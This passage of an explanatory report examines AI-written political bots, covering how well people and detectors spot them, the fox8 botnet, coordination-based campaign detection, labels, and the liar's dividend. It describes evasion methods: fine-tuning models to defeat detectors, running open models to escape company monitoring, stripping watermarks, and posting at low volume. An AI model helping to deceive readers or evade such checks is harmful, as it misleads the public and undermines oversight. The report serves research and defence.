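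The team then fine-tuned the model, training it further on ordinary tweets. The emoji gap fell from 92 points to 5, and most of the other differences nearly disappeared. Fine-tuning each model in the study cost between 3 cents and $26.

### Can people tell?

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants altogether, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, while in six they concluded that people did. Text was the hardest to judge, with only 2 of 24 results clearly above 50 per cent.

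This count probably understates people's accuracy slightly. Twelve of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of participants, so a small group that was right 60 per cent of the time would still count as no better than chance. Across the studies of application essays and academic writing, the average accuracy was 58 per cent.

In the study from Ramos's review that comes closest to political bots, 565 Americans judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or people, and they did no better than chance. A warning may help a great deal. In another study, with only 21 participants, accuracy was 85 per cent among people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot and 52 per cent among those who didn't. The users of r/ChangeMyView had no such warning, which may help explain why none of them reported suspecting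 the bots there.

People seem to assume that a human wrote what they are reading. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67.3 per cent of human posts but only 43.0 per cent of AI-altered posts. The second figure is below 50 per cent partly because readers could answer "don't know". When they did choose, they called the AI-altered posts AI 276 times and human 275 times. They could still tell the two kinds of post apart to some extent, because they called only about 22 per cent of the human posts AI.

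Posts altered by the stronger model were no harder to spot. Readers recognised 48.9 per cent of the posts altered by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 37.2 per cent of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model. Telling the models not to sound like AI made no clear difference to how often readers recognised the posts. The models were reworking human posts, and results could differ for posts that a model writes from scratch.

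People recognise AI posts much more easily when the posts include pictures. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) measured how well people tell AI posts from human ones using d′, the distance between the two kinds of post as readers perceive them, in standard deviations. It was 2.83 for social media posts with images and 0.87 for posts with text alone. At those values, a reader with no bias towards either answer would be right about 92 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. A common giveaway was a mismatch between the picture and the text, which a bot that only writes comments avoids.

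### Can software tell?

Software recognises text in a language model's default style far better than people do, but fine-tuning the model removes much of that advantage. Dawkins and colleagues tested people and detection software on tweets written by GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, a task on which guessing would be right about half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
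|---|---|---|
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| Detector trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |

The middle row applies only if the platform has a large sample of tweets from the operator's own model, which a real operator would keep private. A detector trained on a close substitute is less accurate. For one small fine-tuned model, accuracy was 86.4 per cent when the detector was trained on that model's tweets. It fell to 78.2 per cent when the detector was trained on tweets from a near-identical model, fine-tuned in the same way on more tweets. Detectors trained only on tweets from ordinary models were right 50 to 56 per cent of the time.

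These results are for short posts in English, and longer posts give a detector more text to analyse. The commercial detectors have probably also improved since mid-2025. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), found that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. This is the same weakness, because operators fine-tune models to imitate real users.

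### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023) found an early network of language-model bots because its operator had carelessly let them post ChatGPT's refusals. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, they searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request, and found it in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer then searched for every account that did this and found 1,140.

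The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, not politics. They had 74 followers on average and posted selfies stolen from other sites. They also followed, retweeted and replied to one another. Most were more than seven years old, and each mixed original tweets, replies and retweets in a fairly human way. Botometer, a tool that scores accounts using over 1,000 features, rated almost all of them as human.

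The researchers found 1,205 tweets that revealed they were written by a language model. About 81 per cent were refusals to write harmful or hateful material, and 12 per cent were replies to requests the model could not carry out, such as looking something up on Twitter. Harmless requests rarely lead to a refusal that would reveal the model, so the high share of refusals does not show that the operator mainly wanted abuse.

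Yang and Menczer point out that a simple keyword filter would have removed these tweets. The botnet therefore shows what a careless operator did in 2023, and more careful operators from the same period may never have appeared in anyone's data.

The team also tried to find other bots with OpenAI's text detector, averaging its scores over each account's tweets. This worked fairly well on a test set with equal numbers of fox8 bots and people. But when they applied it to 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815 (41 per cent). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some people had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

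### Why a good detector flags so many real people

Even a much better detector would have this problem, because real users far outnumber bots. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are language-model bots (all numbers here are invented). Its detector catches 90 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the real users.

bots flagged = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

people flagged = 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

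share of flagged accounts that are bots = 9,000 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 31 per cent

More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people. If the platform had only 1,000 bots, the share of flagged accounts that are bots would fall to about 4 per cent. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of bots and people, about 98 per cent of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be bots.

Researchers can reduce false alarms if they accept missing more bots. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), which examined posts about the 2024 US election, used a detector chosen to make this trade-off. In a validation set of about 2,000 posts, 87 to 97 per cent of those it flagged were AI-generated, depending on the platform. That share would be lower where AI-generated posts were rarer than in the validation set.

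Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors can have higher false-positive rates for certain demographic groups and for people with different language skills. Even when a detector correctly identifies text as AI-generated, that does not prove the account is a bot, since its owner may have asked ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph.

A second signal helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If the platform in the example acts only when two such detectors agree, it catches 8,100 bots and wrongly flags 396 people, so about 95 per cent of the flagged accounts are bots. Two text detectors would not achieve this, because someone who happens to write like a language model will probably set off both. The second signal needs to come from something else, such as the account's behaviour.

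### Finding a campaign instead of a bot

In *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) ignored the text completely and looked for state-sponsored trolls in the sequence of an account's actions and the reactions it gets from others. Better writing cannot directly hide an account from this method, although it might change the reactions.

Other researchers look for groups of accounts that behave alike, for example by sharing the same links within minutes of each other. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argues for this approach partly because automated accounts make up only a small part of campaigns whose participants pose as independent citizens. Researchers can use it to detect such a campaign whether people or software run the accounts.

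*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in *PLOS ONE* in November, combined text detection with a search for coordination. Grimme used a GPT model to write messages, mixed them into streams of real posts, and tested several detectors on the individual messages. The best was RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often train to classify text. The method then adds up the detector's results by time, user and topic to find where suspected AI text is concentrated.

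Counting a detector's flags can reveal a campaign even when each flag is unreliable. Suppose people write 1,000 posts an hour about a topic and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of them. A typical hour then produces about 50 flags, and rarely more than 65. If a campaign adds 100 posts in an hour and the detector catches 60 of them, the total rises to about 110, which is clearly abnormal. However, the platform can't tell which flags are correct, and about 50 of the 110 are on posts by real people. A campaign that adds only five posts an hour produces about three extra flags, too few to stand out.

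In Grimme's synthetic scenarios, the method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics, and increasing amounts of AI-generated content. The election findings are less certain because, unlike in the synthetic tests, nobody knows which posts a model wrote. Some of the increase may have come from ordinary users who had started writing with ChatGPT, and ordinary users can also appear coordinated when they post about breaking news at the same time.

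In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted campaigns written by language models among 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels, most of which covered wars and geopolitics. Methods that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed when the messages were reworded, posted without links or spread out over time. Software that compares the meaning of messages, even across languages, found loud campaigns but not quiet ones. It also raised false alarms more often for some political perspectives than for others.

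Their data also show that ordinary behaviour can look coordinated. About one in ten forwarded messages appeared within roughly two minutes of the original. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the region's conflicts as on a typical day that summer.

Language models therefore seem to help low-volume campaigns avoid detection more than high-volume ones. Forty accounts that attack the lead rule in Miller Park every hour remain fairly easy to find, even if they word each post differently, while the dog-walker's single comment under the newspaper story is almost impossible to spot. An operator has trouble posting a lot while staying hidden, which limits how many people even a very persuasive bot can reach.

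### Labels that people believe but ignore

Even if a platform could identify and label every AI-written post, the labels might not make the posts any less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which 1,601 Americans each read an AI-generated message about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Participants were randomly assigned to see the message labelled as written by a human policy expert, labelled as written by an expert AI model, or without a label.

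Reading the message moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference to that shift. The label also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or how likely they were to share it, even though 92 per cent said they believed the label. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

The 9.74 points measure the change from before reading to after, without a control group, though this doesn't affect the comparison between labels. But the AI label was rather flattering because it described an expert model trained in US policy. The team also chose less polarising issues and used factual, logical texts. The data date from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

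An "AI-generated" label may be the wrong warning. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, a label had no effect, but showing people the chatbot's hidden instructions halved its persuasive effect. On social media, the equivalent might be a notice that one operator runs this account and 39 others in the same thread. A platform would have to find the whole network to write that notice.

### Monitoring by AI companies

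OpenAI and Anthropic exposed several operations in 2026 by monitoring how people used their models. A company that does this knows that its model wrote the text, and can often tell the purpose from the operator's instructions. It can then refuse the operator's requests or close the account.

Operators can avoid this monitoring by running an open model privately, and in 2023 Yang and Menczer expected operators to move to open models without safeguards. Detectors can also fail to recognise text from open models, at least in short posts. When Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, GPTZero's accuracy on its tweets fell from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

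The owner of a model can also watermark its text by making the model slightly favour certain words, a pattern that software can detect later. But paraphrasing weakens the signal, and anyone who runs an open model can remove the watermark. Monitoring and watermarks mostly catch operators who use commercial models, whether for convenience or because they want the best ones.

### Verifying accounts

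Account verification makes accounts harder to obtain and does not rely on analysing what they post. Operators do seem to be limited by the supply of working accounts, since IntelEye's co-founder said that most of the accounts it bought did not work. But a check at sign-up would not have stopped fox8, because most of its accounts were years old, and an operator can pay real people for the use of their verified accounts.

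Verification also reduces users' privacy. If a platform asks for identity documents, it may hold a list of the real names behind political accounts, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. People who criticise their government or employer anonymously have the most to lose, and some would stop posting.

Yang and Menczer mention the narrower option of making an account prove that a post is organic before it reaches a large audience. This would spare most users but miss bots that write comments for a few hundred readers at a time.

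### Disclosure laws

The United States has no comprehensive law against AI-run influence operations, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, which describes the rules as of August 2026. California and several other states require the operators of automated accounts to disclose them. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI in campaign messages and only clarified that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. The commission's authority covers candidates and their agents but not foreign governments or private firms abroad.

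The Justice Department acts against foreign operations case by case, using laws on sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents. In July 2024 it disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that had used fake American profiles to post pro-Russian opinions on X. Since January 2026, however, the department has had a task force to challenge state AI laws, which The Regulatory Review says include the bot disclosure laws. In March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Any new federal law would have to respect the First Amendment, which strongly protects anonymous political speech.

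The European Union's AI Act requires clear labels on AI-generated content. A covert operator abroad is unlikely to obey that rule or California's, so disclosure laws mainly affect people and companies that a court can reach. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* found that even domestic campaigns were increasingly using AI, often without disclosing it.

The EU's Digital Services Act may help more with covert bots because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. It requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as coordinated manipulation every year and to give approved researchers access to data. Researchers need data on many accounts to find coordination, and that data has become harder to get. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their study of the fox8 botnet.

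## What do such bots do to trust in online discussion?

Readers can mistake a crowd of bots for real people, or real people for bots. In small experiments, people have changed their opinions faster when several AI agents disagreed with them, but researchers have not yet tested whether covert bots have this effect on a real platform. There is better evidence that people can become too doubtful, as warnings about misinformation and AI have made them more sceptical of accurate news as well as false news.

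### The argument about AI swarms

A false consensus is the appearance of broad agreement created by accounts that one operator controls. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) call this "synthetic consensus" and argue that AI could make it far more convincing. The paper's 22 authors include David Rand, who worked on several of the chatbot experiments, and Filippo Menczer, who helped find the fox8 botnet.

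A "swarm" here means a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts work towards a shared goal but vary their tone and content, adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older botnets make a message look popular by repeating it, whereas a swarm could spread the same opinion through separate communities, using the language of each. Someone who reads objections to a town's dog-lead rule from a dog owner, a young parent and a retired postman might conclude that the whole town is against it, even though one operator runs all three accounts. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the result as the illusion that "everyone is saying this".

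Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional claims, not observed effects. They expect the most harm on platforms that reward coordinated messages and make it hard to see where posts come from. They also think people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) still lists perceived consensus, trust and political participation among the outcomes researchers need to study. It also recommends treating swarms as a matter of degree, since many operations combine automated accounts with human strategists and editors.

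### How forty accounts could change a debate

Suppose 40 residents comment on the lead rule, 24 in favour and 16 against, so 60 per cent of the comments support it. One operator then adds 40 comments against it. Support falls to 24 of 80 comments, or 30 per cent, although no resident has changed their mind.

Following a majority is often sensible, which is why a fake one could work. Suppose a resident has no idea whether dog bites have increased, and that each commenter's judgement is right 60 per cent of the time. One comment claiming an increase makes the odds 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Five independent comments multiply the odds:

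1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6 to 1

The resident can now be 88 per cent confident. If one operator wrote all five comments, they provide no more evidence than one comment, so the resident should be at most 60 per cent confident. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people's combined judgement can beat an expert's, but only if they judge independently.

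A false majority could also affect who speaks. In the 1970s, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer. She called this the spiral of silence. If the 40 bots discouraged half of the rule's 24 supporters from commenting on the next story, that story would have 12 comments in favour and 16 against. Support would appear to be 43 per cent even if the operator had deleted every bot. These numbers are invented. The experiments on AI crowds described next measured opinions or posting in other situations, and did not test whether a false majority silences people.

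A language model would help an operator most with the comments, because it can word each one differently. Likes all look the same, and a crude bot network can supply thousands of them. Earlier experiments cited by Usman and Williamson (2026) in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* found that popularity signals can change how people rate and choose things, so an operator can create part of a false consensus without a language model.

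### Do people follow a crowd of machines?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors gave an obviously wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group at least once. Versions of the experiment with robots have had mixed results, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). One team found no significant conformity when robots merely stated their opinions, but another team found that people followed the robots in a different setup.

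The same review describes an experiment by Kaneko and colleagues in which people watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent. Watching had a larger effect on how much they liked the topic than direct persuasion did. This may be relevant to public threads, where many people read an argument without joining it, although liking a topic differs from taking a political position.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual statement and a question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them from the start. Others had one opponent and two supporters, and for a third group the two supporters changed sides partway through.

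On factual questions, people who faced three opponents changed their opinions fastest. Their opinions moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations further than those of people whose supporters changed sides. These figures count movement in either direction, and some participants became more convinced of their original view. On questions of values, which are central to many political arguments, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

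Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among the agents has an effect regardless of what they say. Their design does not quite establish this, because three opponents also make more arguments than one, and the number of claims is the leading explanation for why chatbots persuade. The participants' written comments may be more useful for comparing bots with spam. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held on to their opinions more firmly. Accounts that sound different from one another might avoid that suspicion, but this evidence comes from one small study conducted in a chat window, not on social media.

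Adding AI participants to a discussion does not necessarily divide people. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants in networks of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a polarising topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI became less polarised than all-human ones. The team calls the findings preliminary, and they may not apply to malicious bots, whose operators would give them a different task.

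Small signs of approval from an openly labelled bot seem to do little. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave awards to Reddit users in 12 non-political forums. One account giving awards looked human, and the other introduced itself as a bot. Across 2,442 cases, including a control group that received nothing, no type of award made people post more in the next 12 hours. People who received an award from the bot for winning a "lottery" posted less, but this may be chance because the team did not correct for its many comparisons. A single award is also very different from a crowd of covert accounts that seem to agree.

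### What simulated crowds can and cannot show

Comparing one account with many is difficult because many accounts usually also post more. Usman and Williamson avoided this problem in a simulation where groups of 12 AI agents debated platform policies for six rounds. In each of the trials they compared, the agents saw 60 posts in total pushing one side, from either one account or four. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved the agents' views 0.06 points more than one account did in simulations with smaller models, and 0.04 points less in those with larger models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

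The result suggests that a network's advantage might come from showing its message more often rather than from seeming to be several people. But Usman and Williamson stress that their study does not estimate effects on people, who may feel social pressure that a simulated agent does not. Simulations can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) used 20,000 simulated users to recreate a Facebook experiment on voting that covered 61 million people, and the simulated effects were about ten times as large as the real ones.

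The simulation provides a good design for a test on people. Researchers could show every participant the same 40 comments about the lead rule, but attribute them to one account for half the participants and to 40 accounts for the rest. Any difference in opinion, or in willingness to comment, would then come from how many people seemed to be commenting.

### Taking real people for bots

Readers who can hardly tell bots from real people can also easily dismiss real people as bots. If 5 per cent of the accounts in a thread are bots and a reader guesses at random which ones they are, about 95 per cent of the accounts they accuse will belong to real people, however many they accuse.

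Political loyalty affects whom people suspect. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) summarises research in which people were more likely to engage with human-like bots that shared their party, and less likely to examine an account when they agreed with it. This finding concerns whom people check rather than whom they accuse, but someone who checks only opponents will miss the bots on their own side and have more chances to accuse real people on the other.

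Even accurate reports about bots can feed this suspicion. A supporter of AI data centres could cite X's claim about a Chinese bot farm to dismiss anyone who complains about an electricity bill, without showing that any particular critic was a bot.

### Does it pay to call the truth fake?

Politicians can exploit this kind of doubt. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit someone gets from calling a true and damaging report fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false and either pointed to the spread of misinformation or blamed political opponents.

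These claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations, compared with no response, when participants had read about the scandal. That would be 4 to 5 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. Support rose among the politician's opponents as well as supporters. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44 per cent of the control group believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who read a false claim. The claims mostly failed when participants had seen the remark on video.

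It is less clear that the politicians benefited from public worry about misinformation. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues also tested a plain denial that did not mention fake news. Calling the story misinformation raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The politicians may have benefited simply from lying, which also worked long before language models existed.

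Real video may now be easier to dismiss as fake. In an online German-language study, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people real footage of an American politician with slurred speech, along with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants who read a supposed reply from the politician calling the video a deepfake (a fake made with AI) rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. But the apology admitted the offence, and every group read a reply, so some of the gap may have arisen because the apology lowered ratings. Most participants were students, and the experiment took place in early 2024.

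The tactic can fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a Sudanese public figure, Ardol, who claimed that a damaging recording was AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the claim, some because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon, and others because they distrusted Ardol. The first reason will become less convincing as models improve.

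None of these cases involved a politician calling genuine critics bots. The closest are the experiments with text, since online comments seldom come with video evidence. A councillor who blamed bots for the objections to the lead rule might persuade some residents to ignore those objections, and the objectors would have trouble proving they were real people.

### How people judge AI outreach

People dislike the idea of AI campaigning even when it is disclosed. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain in February and March 2026. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that opposed their position. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign used a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

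| Effect of using AI instead of a person (seven-point scale) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willingness to take part | no clear effect | no clear effect |

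Willingness to take part was low even with a human campaigner, so it could not fall much further. An operator who counted only conversations might therefore miss the damage to its reputation. Trying to persuade people also had negative effects, especially on how threatened they felt, which rose by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, three to five times the effect of using AI.

Participants read a description of the outreach but did not talk to anyone. A covert bot avoids the penalty for using AI as long as people take it for a person. If someone exposes it, people may react more strongly than they did in this experiment, because they were also deceived. But they often cannot tell who runs the bot, so they might distrust the platform or other users instead.

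### Can bots do harm without persuading anyone?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that bots could damage public debate even if nobody believes them. Once people realise that much of what they read online may come from AI, they may trust other users less, retreat to private groups or stop taking part. Celebrities and politicians could also draw attention away from ordinary users, because readers and ranking systems would give more weight to fame and verification badges as signs of credibility. Some operators might even want their bots to be exposed, since exposure spreads doubt.

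The claim that bots benefit their operators by making people withdraw from online discussion is plausible but hard to disprove, because anyone could count both a successful deception and its exposure as a win for the operator. To support it, researchers would need to show that people withdraw because of bots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey provides a rough baseline. On a seven-point measure of how much people avoid political conversations, the average was 4.39 in the United States and 3.84 in Britain. But these are single measurements about political talk in general, which people had plenty of reasons to avoid before language models existed. A better test would track how often members of a forum post before and after they learn about covert bots, as members of r/ChangeMyView did in April 2025, and would use similar forums as a control group.

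Platforms depend on active users, so they have a reason to act before people leave in large numbers, although Schroeder and colleagues expect them to reduce the problem only as far as their business requires. Crude spam could also make discussion seem pointless by burying the human replies, so clever writing may not be the cause if this happens.

### When the alarm does the damage

If bots do harm by creating doubt, warnings about them may add to that harm. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They showed participants fact-checks, tips for spotting false news or news coverage of misinformation. The material generally reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland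 and largely insignificant in Hong Kong.

Warnings about AI can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, *Echoes of Doubt* tested videos about what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can do, including how people can use them to create political disinformation. The videos made participants more likely to call online news false but no better at telling false stories from true ones.

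Doubt that extends to true and false stories alike can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose someone reads 90 true stories and 10 false ones, and believes 70 per cent of the true stories and 40 per cent of the false ones. They make 27 mistakes about true stories and 4 about false ones, or 31 in total. If a warning lowers both rates by 10 points, they make 36 and 3 mistakes, or 39 in total. Such a warning reduces total mistakes only if false stories outnumber true ones. Similarly, a reader who distrusts every stranger because some are bots will be fooled less often but will dismiss many more real people.

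Loss of trust does not always make people withdraw, though. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues ran a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, showing readers how hard it is to identify AI-generated images. Trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 per cent immediately afterwards. After five months, about a third fewer subscribers had left than would have otherwise. *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* likewise found that such coverage lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. People in doubt may turn to a source they consider reliable, which helps newspapers but not necessarily a discussion between strangers.

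These studies tested warnings about false news and images, not about bots in comment threads, so they are only indirect evidence that alarm about bots makes people suspect each other. They also do not show that investigators should keep quiet, because platforms and users cannot respond to operations they do not know about. But it may be hard to warn people without also making them doubt true claims. Hoes and colleagues tested revised fact-checks and tips, as well as coverage explaining that misinformation usually has limited reach and effects, and these versions generally still increased scepticism about true claims.

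Labels on individual posts would be more specific than a general warning. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would mark posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. But when bots are rare, even a good detector can flag more real people than bots. Readers who trusted its labels would then be ignoring mostly real people.
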